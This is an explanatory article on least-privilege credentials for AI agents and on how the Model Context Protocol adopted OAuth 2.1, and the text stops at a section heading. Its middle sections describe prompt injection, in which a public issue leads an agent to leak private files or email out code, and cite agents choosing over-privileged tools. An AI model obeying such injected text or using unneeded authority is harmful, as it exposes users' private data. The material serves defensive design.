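# Least-privilege credentials for AI agents and the adoption of OAuth 2.1 in agent protocols

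## How an AI agent is given access to a tool

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call for a task. A tool is an operation the agent can call, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending a message. Most useful tools access someone's account, so the agent needs a credential, which is data that a service accepts as evidence that a request is authorized. The credential also limits the damage when something goes wrong, because the service rejects any request the credential doesn't permit. Security engineers have long recommended least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its task requires. The rule is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software because nobody specifies in advance which operations an agent will call.

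Much of the current work on this problem concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which AI applications discover and call tools. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published it in November 2024. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for online identity, judged MCP more widely adopted than its rivals and noted that its initial design had no authentication. The March 2025 revision added OAuth 2.1, the latest version of a framework that websites and mobile apps have used for years to delegate access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions.

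### One request from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks the assistant in a code editor to summarise a repository's open issues. The repository is on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and issues are notes that report bugs or request changes. GitHub runs an MCP server with tools for reading and changing data on the site.

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the editor is called the host, the application that runs the conversation, connects to the language model and enforces the user's security settings. According to the MCP architecture page, the host creates a separate client for each MCP server, the program that offers the tools. The client makes the requests to that server.

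The client first sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with the name of each tool, a description and a schema of the inputs it expects, and the host gives these definitions to the model together with the developer's question. One of the tools that GitHub (2026) documents for its server is `list_issues`. It requires the repository's owner and name and accepts an optional filter by state; without the filter it returns closed issues along with the open ones. So the model has to choose the right tool and also fill in the right arguments. It produces a structured call, and the client sends it to the server in the format of the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), here without the version metadata that every request must also carry:

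```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "list_issues",
    "arguments": {
      "owner": "example-org",
      "repo": "web-shop",
      "state": "OPEN"
    }
  }
}
```

The server checks the inputs, makes its own request to GitHub's programming interface (API) and returns the issues as text. The host adds that text to the conversation, and the model writes the summary.

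The message above does not identify the developer or contain a secret. Over HTTP, the client sends the credential separately in a header, so the token does not have to appear in the text that the model reads. The server receives little besides the call. MCP's design principles keep the full conversation with the host, which protects the user's privacy but prevents the server from comparing a call with what the user asked for.

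The host and the user are responsible for that comparison. The Model Context Protocol's official page on tools describes them as "model-controlled" and adds that a human SHOULD always be able to deny a call. In technical standards, a capitalized SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may depart from for good reason, unlike MUST, which marks an absolute requirement. An editor that runs some calls without asking therefore does not necessarily violate the protocol.

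### Local and remote servers

The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines two standard transports, or ways of carrying messages. With stdio (standard input and output), the client starts the server as a subprocess on the user's machine, and the two exchange lines of text. With Streamable HTTP, the server runs independently, and each message from the client is an HTTP request to a single address. The protocol's introductory guide gives a filesystem server as an example of a local server and the server of Sentry, an error-monitoring service, as an example of a remote one. A local server typically has one client, but a remote server typically has many, so it needs to tell callers apart before it accesses anyone's private data.

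GitHub's server comes in both forms. To run it locally, the developer creates a token on GitHub's website and stores it in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. The server reads the token and attaches it to its requests to GitHub. The Model Context Protocol's authorization specification recommends this arrangement for stdio servers, which SHOULD NOT follow its OAuth rules and should instead take credentials from the environment. In practice, the token often ends up in a file. GitHub's documentation notes that some applications, such as the editor Windsurf, require the token in the configuration file itself, and advises developers to restrict access to such files and keep them out of version control.

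For the remote form, the client must present a credential with every HTTP request, and the MCP server then needs its own credential to call the service behind it. This second step is easy to overlook with GitHub, which operates both the MCP server and the service, but it is more obvious when one company's MCP server calls another company's API. South reported in October 2025 that MCP had not fully standardized this step and that developers often used custom implementations.

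An HTTP server can also run on the user's own machine, so the two transports do not correspond exactly to local and remote servers. A malicious website may be able to reach such a local server through the user's browser, using a technique called DNS rebinding. The Model Context Protocol's transport rules therefore require HTTP servers to check where a request originated, and recommend that local servers accept connections only from the same machine and authenticate every connection.

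Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a server that reports the weather may not need it. The MCP tutorial strongly recommends authorization when a server accesses user-specific data, such as emails or documents, or when an organization needs to audit who did what.

### The credentials an agent may hold

The crudest way to give an agent access to a tool is to give it the account's password. A password proves only that the sender knows it, and an agent that logs in with it can generally do whatever the account's owner can. The owner can revoke the agent's access by changing the password, but that also locks out every other program that relied on the old one.

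A static API key is a long random string that a service issues for programs to send with their requests. It shows that the sender has the key for a certain account or project, but usually does not identify the person or program sending the request. The key commonly keeps working for months or years, until whoever administers the account deletes it.

A personal access token is a key that a user creates so that a program can act in the user's name. It proves that the sender has a token created by that user. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* compares these tokens to passwords and warns that the older "classic" type can reach every repository in the organizations its owner can access, as well as all the owner's personal repositories. Newer, fine-grained tokens have narrower permissions, but users can still give them an infinite lifetime unless their organization or enterprise has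 set a maximum. GitHub removes personal access tokens that nobody has used for a year.

The user who created a personal access token can delete it. Administrators of an organization, such as the user's employer, can also inspect the fine-grained tokens that reach its data and revoke their access, as GitHub's *Reviewing and revoking personal access tokens in your organization* explains. South complains that agents often act indistinguishably from the people they represent. A personal access token makes this likely, because the service receives the user's own token whether the user or an agent sent the request.

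An OAuth access token proves that an authorization server has granted a particular client certain permissions, usually on behalf of a particular user. The client sends the token with each request. The authorization server often also issues a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the client uses only to obtain new access tokens. Clients must keep refresh tokens confidential, and under MCP's rules they must not assume they will receive one. The user or an administrator can revoke the grant at the authorization server, which then stops issuing tokens to that client. An access token that has already been issued may still work until it expires, depending on how the receiving service checks it.

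When GitHub (2025) added OAuth 2.1 to its remote server, it called the new method more secure than personal access tokens because the credentials are short-lived and the client refreshes them automatically. GitHub is describing its own product, but its reasoning about credential lifetime is sound. However, an OAuth token does not necessarily permit less than the token it replaces. For example, GitHub's documentation lists the same broad permission, `repo`, as required for both reading issues and opening a pull request (proposing a change to the code).

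### OAuth's four roles

OAuth lets a program access someone's account without being given the password. The account owner approves a stated set of permissions with a service that both sides trust, which then issues the program its own token.

Four parties take part. The user, whom the standard calls the resource owner, is the developer in the example. The client is the program that requests access; in MCP, this is the MCP client in the editor. The authorization server gets approval from the user or an administrator and issues the tokens. The resource server holds the data or operations and checks the tokens that clients present; in MCP, this is the MCP server. One operator may run both servers. South recommends that an MCP server leave login and permission decisions to a dedicated authorization server, partly so that a company's administrators can govern all its agents from one place.

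A scope is a named permission, such as `files:read`, attached to a token. A token's audience is the service that the authorization server issued it for, and no other service should accept it. A bearer token works for anyone who holds it.

When the developer's request reaches a remote server that follows MCP's authorization rules, the server checks that the token is valid and unexpired and that its audience is that server. If a check fails, the server rejects the request, using HTTP error 401 if the token is invalid or expired. If the token is good but lacks a scope that the operation needs, the server should return error 403 and name the missing scope. The server may also have filtered the list of tools beforehand, so that the model was offered only those that the token's scopes allow.

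South points out that these checks require authenticating the agent's software as a client and, separately, authenticating the user and recording which permissions the user meant to delegate. OAuth handles both before the first tool call, but it doesn't control how the model then uses those permissions.

### Stolen credentials and misled agents

A credential can cause harm if someone steals it or if the agent that rightly holds it misuses it. A defence against theft may do nothing to prevent misuse.

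The more familiar problem is theft, which can happen when a developer accidentally publishes a configuration file, a token appears in a log, or an attacker takes over an MCP server and collects the tokens that clients send to it. The thief then calls the service directly. The request bypasses both the agent and the editor, so a confirmation prompt in the editor cannot stop it. If the stolen credential is a bearer token, the resource server cannot distinguish the thief from the legitimate client by the token alone.

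In misuse, the credential stays where it belongs. The usual cause is prompt injection: text in an agent's input that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Strangers can normally file issues on a public repository, and one of them might use an issue to instruct any AI assistant that reads it to fetch a settings file from the company's private repository and post the contents as a comment. When the developer asks for a summary of the issues, `list_issues` returns the stranger's text with the others, and the model may treat it as part of its task. GitHub's server has tools for both steps, `get_file_contents` and `add_issue_comment`. If the server is running with a classic personal access token that has the `repo` permission, the token covers the private repository too.

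Each of those calls would pass every check described above, because the token is genuine and unexpired, it has the right audience and sufficient scope, and the registered client sent it. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority. For them, the question is whether the right person authorized the particular action, which possession of a credential does not establish. Their argument comes from access-control theory, so it does not show how often such attacks succeed. But it fits the example closely, because the developer delegated only the reading of some issues and the token allowed much more.

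An agent can misuse a tool even when no attacker is involved. South observes that agents work from loose instructions, forwarded emails and scanned documents, whereas older software had a button click as a clear record of what the user wanted. An assistant told to tidy up old issues may close several hundred that the team still needs.

A compromised MCP server can steal the tokens it receives and return text that misleads the model. To address the second risk, MCP's rules state that clients MUST treat a server's annotations about how its tools behave as untrusted unless the server is trusted. Clients also SHOULD check results before passing them to the model and show the user a tool's inputs before calling it.

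Narrow permissions limit the harm from both a stolen token and a misled agent, while short lifetimes and key binding help mainly against theft. A token that expires after ten minutes is useless to a thief who finds it the next day, but ten minutes is enough time for a misled agent to do harm, and its client can refresh the token anyway. Binding a token to one client's cryptographic key stops a thief who has copied only the token, but makes no difference when the misled agent is that client. If the developer's token could only read issues in the one repository, neither the thief nor the misled agent could use it to open the private settings file or post a comment.

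## Least privilege and how much a compromised agent can reach

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), proposed that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main aim was to limit the damage from an accident or error. They added that limiting how many programs hold a privilege also reduces how many must be audited when it is misused.

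Applying least privilege to an agent requires a measure of what the agent can do. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, define a permission as an operation paired with a resource, such as reading the issues of the repository `web-shop`. An agent's effective authority at a given moment is the set of all permissions it can exercise, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach.

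The indirect part of that definition matters in MCP. When the developer runs GitHub's server locally, the model never sees the token but can have the server use it, so everything the token permits through the server's tools counts towards the agent's authority. Some permissions also let their holder gain others. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, an administrator who wants to know whether a user called O'Hara could read a certain file has to check whether O'Hara has access to it, whether he can change the list of people with access, and whether he can change who edits that list. Similarly, an agent that can read a configuration file containing a database password may also be able to reach the database.

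Harm also depends on how long the authority lasts and where the credential works. If only GitHub accepts the developer's token, a thief cannot use it to open the company's mail. Microsoft (2023) noted that a stolen token in its cloud could stay valid for an hour or more. Parkinson and colleagues combine breadth and time in a measure called authority-time, which adds up the extra authority an agent holds over the length of a task. By that measure, six minutes of write access counts for less than twenty.

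### The GitHub example in numbers

Parkinson and colleagues use release 1.11.0 of GitHub's MCP server, from August 2026. They report that a classic personal access token with the `repo` scope gives an agent access to about 40 of the server's tools, including 16 that can make changes, and that the tools work on every repository the user can access. An agent needs only two read-only tools in a single repository to summarise that repository's open issues.

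Suppose the developer can access 50 repositories, the number the same paper uses in an illustration where 48 of them are private. The token then gives access to 40 × 50 = 2,000 pairs, 800 of which can change something. The agent needs only 2 × 1 = 2 pairs to write its summary, so the other 1,998, or 99.9%, are unnecessary for the task.

| What the credential allows | Tools | Repositories | Pairs |
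|---|---|---|---|
| Everything under the `repo` scope | 40 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Reading only | 24 | 50 | 1,200 |
| Everything, in one repository | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Reading only, in one repository | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| The two tools the task needs, in one repository | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Taking away write access removes 40% of the pairs, while confining the token to one repository removes 98%. The second figure depends on the assumed number of repositories, and would be 67% for a developer with only three. GitHub's fine-grained tokens allow both restrictions. Parkinson and colleagues say that a token limited to reading one repository would have prevented a published attack in which text in a public repository led an agent to leak its user's private ones. A developer may be able to restrict the token further. When GitHub introduced these tokens, DevClass counted 25 types of per-repository permission, most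 of which could be set to read-only, read-write or no access.

The count is rough because it treats each tool as one operation on one repository, whereas a single tool may create and edit issues, and a search tool may cover many repositories. Tool counts also vary with what one includes. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives over 90 tools for the same server, but that figure includes every tool in an earlier version, regardless of scope. The figure of 2,000 applies to a misled agent, which can only use the server's tools. Someone who steals the token can call GitHub's API directly for any operation the scope covers, whether or not the server has a tool for it.

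### Authority that no request names

The call to `list_issues` specified a tool, an owner and a repository, but no permission. GitHub's server attached the developer's token, which covers all 50 repositories, so the call would also have succeeded if the model had named a private repository instead of `web-shop`. This is ambient authority, which means permission that applies to a request without being specified in it.

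The usual contrast is with a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object it names. Suppose the editor attached a ticket for the issues of `web-shop` to each call made for this task, and the server had no other credential. A call for the payroll repository would fail because it would have no valid ticket, whatever the model had been made to write.

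Ambient authority is convenient, and it is often tolerable in an ordinary program because the programmer wrote the repository's name into the code. An agent's model instead generates the name from everything in its context, including issues that strangers wrote. An attacker can therefore use an issue to choose which repository the agent acts on with the developer's token, which is another case of the confused deputy problem.

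Local servers can have the same problem with files. A server running as an ordinary process under the user's account can normally open whatever the user can open. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of a file tool with read and write access to the whole home directory when it needs only one project folder. Surapani and colleagues cite research by Bühler and colleagues, which found that MCP servers frequently run with broad access to the host machine.

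A narrower OAuth token reduces ambient authority without removing it. An agent with a token for reading issues in five repositories can read them in all five, even if the user mentioned only one.

### Why nobody can list an agent's needs in advance

A nightly backup script reads the same tables and writes to the same storage every time, so its author can list the operations in the code and request exactly the permissions they require.

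Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that this method does not work for agents because they discover tools and other agents while they run, so nobody can define the system's boundary at design time. In their example, a user asks an agent to write tests for a new feature. The agent decides to open a design document on a shared drive and later delegates pushing the code to another agent, so one request crosses two separate permission systems. Ibrahim and Li conclude that listing every allowed operation is infeasible and that organizations should limit which resources an agent can reach, using the access rules they already have. The GitHub arithmetic supports focusing on resources. But an agent that inherits all of an employee's rights also inherits any the employee doesn't need, so reusing existing rules helps only if something narrows those rights before the agent receives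 them.

The problem grows when one credential serves many tasks. After the summary, the developer may ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and then to look at another repository. If the assistant gets ten tasks in a day, each needing five pairs that no other task needs, a token that lasts all day must cover 50 pairs, 45 of which are unneeded during any one task. *Granite* (2025), a study of GitHub's automated jobs, applies a similar test on a smaller scale by classing a job as over-privileged if any step would receive a permission that only another step needs.

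An agent's tools can also change. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, almost all MCP hosts automatically enable new tools when a server adds them. If a remote server added a tool for deleting repositories, and the server's credential allowed deletion, the agent could call the tool without anyone's approval.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reissue an employee's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions when someone assigns it. However capable the agent is, it cannot misuse a credential it never receives. The paper presents this approach as feasible but not yet ready for deployment.

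This seems right for "summarise the open issues in `web-shop`", which names both the operation and the resource. It is less convincing for "fix the failing build", because the cause may lie in a repository that neither the developer nor the agent has considered. Parkinson and colleagues cite research that found the authority estimated for a task could be too narrow or too broad. So a list made at deployment is inadequate, and even one made for each task will sometimes be wrong.

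Even when the task is fully specified, there may be no single "least" set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the permission tables that software companies publish. Google's tables cover 517 APIs, and where an operation lists several scopes, any one is sufficient and the developer chooses. The paper reports a case in which two permissions are both sufficient and minimal, neither covers everything the other does, and Microsoft's privilege rating gives them the same value. In a hypothetical example, one permission opens a single customer's full record and another opens the names of all customers. Either is enough to look up that customer's name. The rule of least privilege doesn't determine which to grant, so someone has to judge which data matters more.

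### How common excess permission is

Excess permission is normal in systems that people configure by hand, though the figures that authors tend to quote need some care.

GitHub workflows are scripts that GitHub runs automatically when something happens in a repository, such as a developer submitting a change. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan et al., 2022) examined 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories and classed 99.8% as over-privileged because they could write to the repository as well as read it. Write access was GitHub's default at the time. Only 900 workflows set their own permissions, and 62% of those set them to read-only.

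The 99.8% therefore mostly shows how rarely developers change a default. It is not based on comparing the permissions each workflow held with those it used. The researchers also found their repositories by searching for events generated by GitHub's automation account up to July 2021. This over-represents workflows that act on their repository, and some of those must have needed write access.

GitHub (2023) has since made read-only the default for new enterprises, independent organizations and personal repositories. It did not change existing settings, and a new repository in an older organization inherits the organization's setting. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) still found that 71.2% of the workflows it analysed declared no permissions, but after GitHub's change a missing declaration no longer implies write access. Changing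 the default probably removed more excess permissions than advising developers to set permissions themselves would have.

The usual figure for cloud computing comes from a 2023 Microsoft post promoting its identity products. It reported that identities, meaning the accounts of people and programs, used only 1% of the permissions they held across several cloud providers. The post also said that more than 60% of the identities were inactive. Inactive accounts use none of their permissions, so they lower the average. If all identities held the same number of permissions and exactly 60% were inactive, the active ones would be using 2.5% of theirs.

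Other vendor figures are similar. Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) said that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. Its *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* (2024) put use at 2% of 51,000 permissions, half of which Microsoft considered high-risk. Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use* cites a figure of 5.3% across users and roles from the security company Permiso. Microsoft and Permiso both sell cloud security, so they have an interest in reporting low usage. Some unused permissions may still be necessary, since an engineer may need the right to restore a backup once in three years. But even if the true share of permissions used were ten times Microsoft's 1%, 90% would go unused.

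These studies cover people and conventional software, where excess permissions can go unnoticed for years because their holders never use most of them. An agent is more likely to use them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a benchmark by Yang and colleagues that tested 11 language-model agents in 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose a tool with more privilege than they needed in over 30% of cases, although a less privileged one would have worked. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that the benchmark's reviewers discarded scenarios where "the privilege contrast is ambiguous", so the remaining choices were relatively clear.

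### Do narrower credentials mean less harm?

The argument for narrow credentials starts from the claim that even a badly misled agent can cause only what its effective authority allows, which is true by definition. In practice, an administrator limits the credentials the organization has issued, but the agent's effective authority can be larger if, for example, a tool server has kept an old token. Parkinson and colleagues propose a system that lends agents extra authority for short periods against a budget, and they describe full coverage of every route as its most demanding assumption.

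The argument also assumes that nobody knows beforehand which permission an attacker or a confused model will misuse. If administrators knew, they could block that one operation and allow the rest.

A further premise, that removing unneeded permissions doesn't hinder the user, holds when the estimate of what the task needs is correct. When the estimate is too narrow, the agent has to stop and ask for more access. People tend to say yes, so a narrow credential can widen quickly. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

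Where these premises hold, the conclusion follows from simple set theory. Let A be the agent's current authority, B a smaller set contained in A, and H(X) the worst harm possible with a set X. Any harmful sequence of actions possible with B is also possible with A, so H(B) ≤ H(A). The two values can be equal, so reducing the agent's authority can leave the worst possible harm unchanged.

One objection to counting pairs is that the count does not measure how much harm each permission can do. An agent that may write to a single payroll table holds only one pair but can corrupt everyone's salary data. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weighting reads as 1, writes as 3 and administrative operations as 9. On that scale, the classic token in the GitHub example scores 1,200 + 2,400 = 3,600, against 2 for the task. But the weights ignore confidentiality, so reading a public issue and reading a file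 of customer data both score 1. Parkinson and colleagues say the weights are not estimates of loss. They also concede that limiting authority over time "limits exposure rather than harm", because a disclosure can happen in seconds. For irreversible actions, they would either forbid the permission or require approval for each use.

This objection refutes any claim that removing 99.9% of the pairs makes an agent 99.9% safer. The inequality still holds, and the objection gives administrators a reason to look hardest at the permissions that remain after the cut.

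The other objection is that several harmless permissions can be dangerous together. With only its two read-only tools, the assistant in the example can read a malicious issue and produce a bad summary, but it has no private data to leak and no tool to send it with. If the developer gives it read access to one private repository and connects a mail server with a single tool for sending messages, the number of pairs is still small and each permission is ordinary. But a stranger can now use an issue to instruct the agent to email the private code to an outside address. According to *MCP-38*, whoever manipulates the agent gains the combined capabilities of all the loaded tools, so somebody who reviews each server separately will miss the problem.

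Cutting permissions also reduces the number of ways an agent can combine them. Forty tools form 9,880 groups of three, while 20 tools form only 1,140, so halving the tools removes about 88% of the groups. This does not help when the task itself needs a dangerous combination. An assistant that answers customers' emails has to read messages from strangers, look up private orders and send replies, so there is no reason under least privilege to remove any of those permissions. Some designs therefore forbid certain combinations outright, but Surapani and colleagues count limits on aggregated permissions among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

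## How the Model Context Protocol adopted OAuth 2.1

To restrict an agent to two tools in one repository, its credential must be able to specify that restriction and the server must check it. The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), from November 2024, had no rules for either. Its maintainers have since revised the protocol four times. Under the current rules, a client that has never contacted a server can find out who issues tokens for it, send the user there for approval and get a token intended only for that server.

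### Five versions in twenty months

| Version | What it changed for authorization |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No authorization framework |
| 26 March 2025 | Adopted OAuth 2.1; an MCP server could issue its own tokens |
| 18 June 2025 | Made MCP servers resource servers; required protected resource metadata and resource indicators |
| 25 November 2025 | Added client ID metadata documents and requests for further scopes |
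| 28 July 2026 | Deprecated dynamic client registration; required clients to check the issuer; removed protocol sessions |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) adopted OAuth 2.1 in March 2025, though the change is often dated to June. The list of changes for March opens with "a comprehensive authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1". The June revision made the MCP server an OAuth resource server and left issuing tokens to an authorization server. It also required clients to name the server they wanted a token for, using a parameter called a resource indicator.

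The November 2025 revision dealt mainly with clients and servers that have no prior relationship. It let a client identify itself with the URL of a client ID metadata document, in which the client's publisher describes it. The revision also specified how a server requests an additional scope when the token lacks one that an operation needs.

In July 2026 the maintainers deprecated the older method, dynamic client registration, in which a client signs itself up with each authorization server. They also required clients to check which authorization server an approval came from. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* sets a minimum of twelve months between deprecation and removal, so dynamic registration will last until at least the end of July 2027. Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, announced that new versions will generally appear every March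 and September, starting on 30 March 2027. The July 2026 version stays current until then, and the first regular release that could drop dynamic registration is the one planned for September 2027.

The Model Context Protocol removed sessions in July 2026, which also removed a way for servers to mishandle credentials. Under the November 2025 rules, a client began with an `initialize` exchange, and the server could reply with a session ID for the client to repeat on every later request. The rules also required the access token on each of those requests, but a careless developer could check the token once and then trust the session ID. The session ID then acted as a second bearer credential outside OAuth's rules.

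Servers that need to remember something between calls can instead return a handle, such as a shopping basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) prefer this approach in *The 2026-07-28 Specification* because the model can see the handle and carry it from one tool to another. For the same reason, a server should not accept a handle as proof of identity. A stranger's text in the model's input could lead the model to send someone else's basket number, so the server must still check that the basket belongs to the user named in the token.

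### Why the March 2025 design drew criticism

The March 2025 rules let an MCP server act as its own authorization server. For example, a company might build an MCP server for another company's calendar service. When a user connected, the MCP server would send the user to the calendar service to log in, store the token it received from that service, and issue its own token to the MCP client. The Model Context Protocol described such a server as an OAuth client to the third party and an OAuth authorization server to the MCP client.

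So the company's developers had to write or install a token issuer as well as a calendar tool. They had to register clients, protect the codes and tokens they issued, and track which of their tokens depended on which calendar token. Mistakes in this kind of code are easy to make and serious.

Large organizations had a different complaint. Most already run an authorization server where employees log in and administrators grant and withdraw access. If a company used 20 MCP servers that each issued tokens, an administrator would have to cut off a departing employee in 20 places. The design also made break-ins more damaging, because an attacker who took over an MCP server could create new tokens for it in any user's name.

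Under the March text, the authorization server could be a separate service, according to a note beside the example (Model Context Protocol, 2025). But clients had no standard way to learn from an MCP server that its authorization server was elsewhere. According to Descope, a company that sells login and authorization services, clients that found no other information fell back on the default addresses `/authorize`, `/token` and `/register`. Those defaults suited an MCP server that handled authorization itself.

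MCP's initial authorization rules lacked protected resource metadata, a short document in which a resource server lists the authorization servers whose tokens it accepts. Participants discussing the rules had considered it, but the standard was still a draft at the time. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards as numbered RFCs, issued it as RFC 9728 in April 2025, and MCP's June revision made it mandatory.

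Parecki (2025), a co-author of the OAuth 2.1 draft, said the June changes were meant to make MCP "more compatible with existing OAuth systems". He described the new arrangement as a dedicated authorization server separate from the MCP server. The rules separate the two roles, but the July 2026 text still allows one operator to host both together, so a small developer can ship a single product. A company that already has an authorization server can point its MCP server to it.

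### What OAuth 2.1 changes

The IETF published OAuth 2.0 in 2012 as a framework with many options, some of which turned out to be unsafe. OAuth 2.1 gathers the corrections made since then into one document. It adds little that a careful OAuth 2.0 developer wasn't already doing.

OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 are both built around the authorization code flow. The user approves access in a browser, the authorization server sends the client a short-lived code through that browser, and the client exchanges the code for a token over a direct connection. OAuth 2.1 makes Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) a standard part of this flow. PKCE, which began in 2015 as an extension for mobile apps, stops anyone who intercepts the code from exchanging it. The OAuth 2.1 draft has a narrow exception for some clients that can store a secret securely, but MCP has required PKCE for all clients since March 2025.

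OAuth 2.1 drops two other ways of getting a token. In the implicit grant, the authorization server put the access token in the redirect URL, where browser history or a script on the page could expose it. In the password grant, the user typed a password into the client, which sent it to the authorization server. This defeats the main purpose of OAuth and would be especially dangerous with an agent, because the password could end up in the conversation that the model reads.

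OAuth 2.1 also has stricter rules for redirect addresses, which clients register so the authorization server knows where to return the user. Under OAuth 2.0, some authorization servers accepted any address that began with the registered one. If a page on the client's site forwarded visitors elsewhere, an attacker could use it to steal the authorization code. OAuth 2.1 requires an exact match, except that a desktop program listening on the user's own machine may vary the port number.

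The new refresh token rules apply to public clients, which are programs such as desktop editors that cannot hide a secret from the person who installed them. OAuth 2.1 requires these clients' refresh tokens either to be tied to a cryptographic key or to be rotated, which means replaced at each use. MCP's rules are narrower, because Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires authorization servers to rotate the tokens. In March 2025, MCP only recommended rotation.

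OAuth 2.1 was still a draft when MCP's July 2026 revision appeared. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* lists it as "OAuth 2.1 IETF DRAFT" and cites version 13 in most places but version 14 in its rules on refresh tokens. The March 2025 text had cited version 12. A vendor that advertises OAuth 2.1 compliance is therefore claiming to follow a text that can still change. The practical risk is small, because PKCE and most of the other parts have been published standards or official recommendations for some time.

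### From a refused request to an authorized call

Suppose the developer's editor connects for the first time to an MCP server at `mcp.example.com` that can list a repository's issues. The client sends a request without a token, and the server refuses it:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer scope="issues:read",
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp"
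```

The header gives the address of the server's protected resource metadata and the scope the client should request. If the address is missing, the client tries two standard locations on the server, first one that includes the server's path and then one at the root of the site. The document it retrieves might look like this:

```json
{
  "resource": "https://mcp.example.com/mcp",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://auth.example.com"],
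  "scopes_supported": ["issues:read"]
}
```

The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, stresses that this lookup is deterministic, so the agent never has to guess where to ask for permission and nobody can talk it into using the wrong place. This is better than leaving the choice to a language model. But the MCP server writes the document, so a malicious server can list an authorization server that its own operator controls. The metadata only identifies the issuer the server accepts, so the user still has to decide whether to trust the server and the issuer.

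Next, the client requests a second metadata document from the authorization server, which gives the addresses for requesting approval and tokens. Older OAuth software and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, publish this document in different places, so the client may have to try up to three. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the issuer named in the document to match exactly the one the client was looking for. A document from `attacker.example` that names `honest.example` as its issuer fails this check, and the client must not use it.

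The client also checks for the field `code_challenge_methods_supported`, which shows that the authorization server supports PKCE. If the field is absent, the client must stop. OpenID Connect does not define this field, so the rule can exclude a provider that supports PKCE but omits the field.

After obtaining a client ID, the client creates the PKCE values and opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The request is a single long address, broken here into lines:

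```text
https://auth.example.com/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=https%3A%2F%2Feditor.example%2Fclient.json
  &redirect_uri=http%3A%2F%2Flocalhost%3A8976%2Fcallback
  &scope=issues%3Aread
  &state=k3v9x
  &code_challenge=E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
  &code_challenge_method=S256
  &resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmcp.example.com%2Fmcp
```

The `resource` parameter names the MCP server for which the client wants the token. The `state` value is a random string that the client expects to get back, so that it can discard replies to requests it never made. The developer logs in, sees what the editor is asking for and approves it. The authorization server then sends the browser back to the editor, which is listening on the developer's own machine:

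```http
HTTP/1.1 302 Found
Location: http://localhost:8976/callback?code=c7Rk2mQ8&state=k3v9x&iss=https%3A%2F%2Fauth.example.com
```

The client compares `iss`, the issuer, with the authorization server it recorded earlier. If they match, it sends the code directly to that server together with the PKCE verifier:

```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example.com
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

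grant_type=authorization_code
&code=c7Rk2mQ8
&client_id=https%3A%2F%2Feditor.example%2Fclient.json
&code_verifier=dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk
&resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmcp.example.com%2Fmcp
```

(The line breaks in the body are again only for reading.) The reply contains an access token and perhaps a refresh token. The client can now repeat its original request or call a tool:

```http
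POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.example.com
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOiJSUzI1NiIs...
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: list_issues
Content-Type: application/json
```

The body is a `tools/call` message with the repository's owner and name. The two headers that begin with `Mcp-` are new in the July 2026 version. They let a gateway, a program that filters traffic in front of the server, allow or block a tool by name without parsing the body. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), servers reject a request whose headers and body disagree, because a client could otherwise name a harmless tool in the header and a dangerous one in the body. The sample call that developers might copy from the official authorization page is still a GET request, although the July 2026 version removed the GET endpoint.

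The user sees only the login and approval pages. The client does everything else, and the model doesn't need to see the code, the verifier or the token.

### Why an intercepted code is useless

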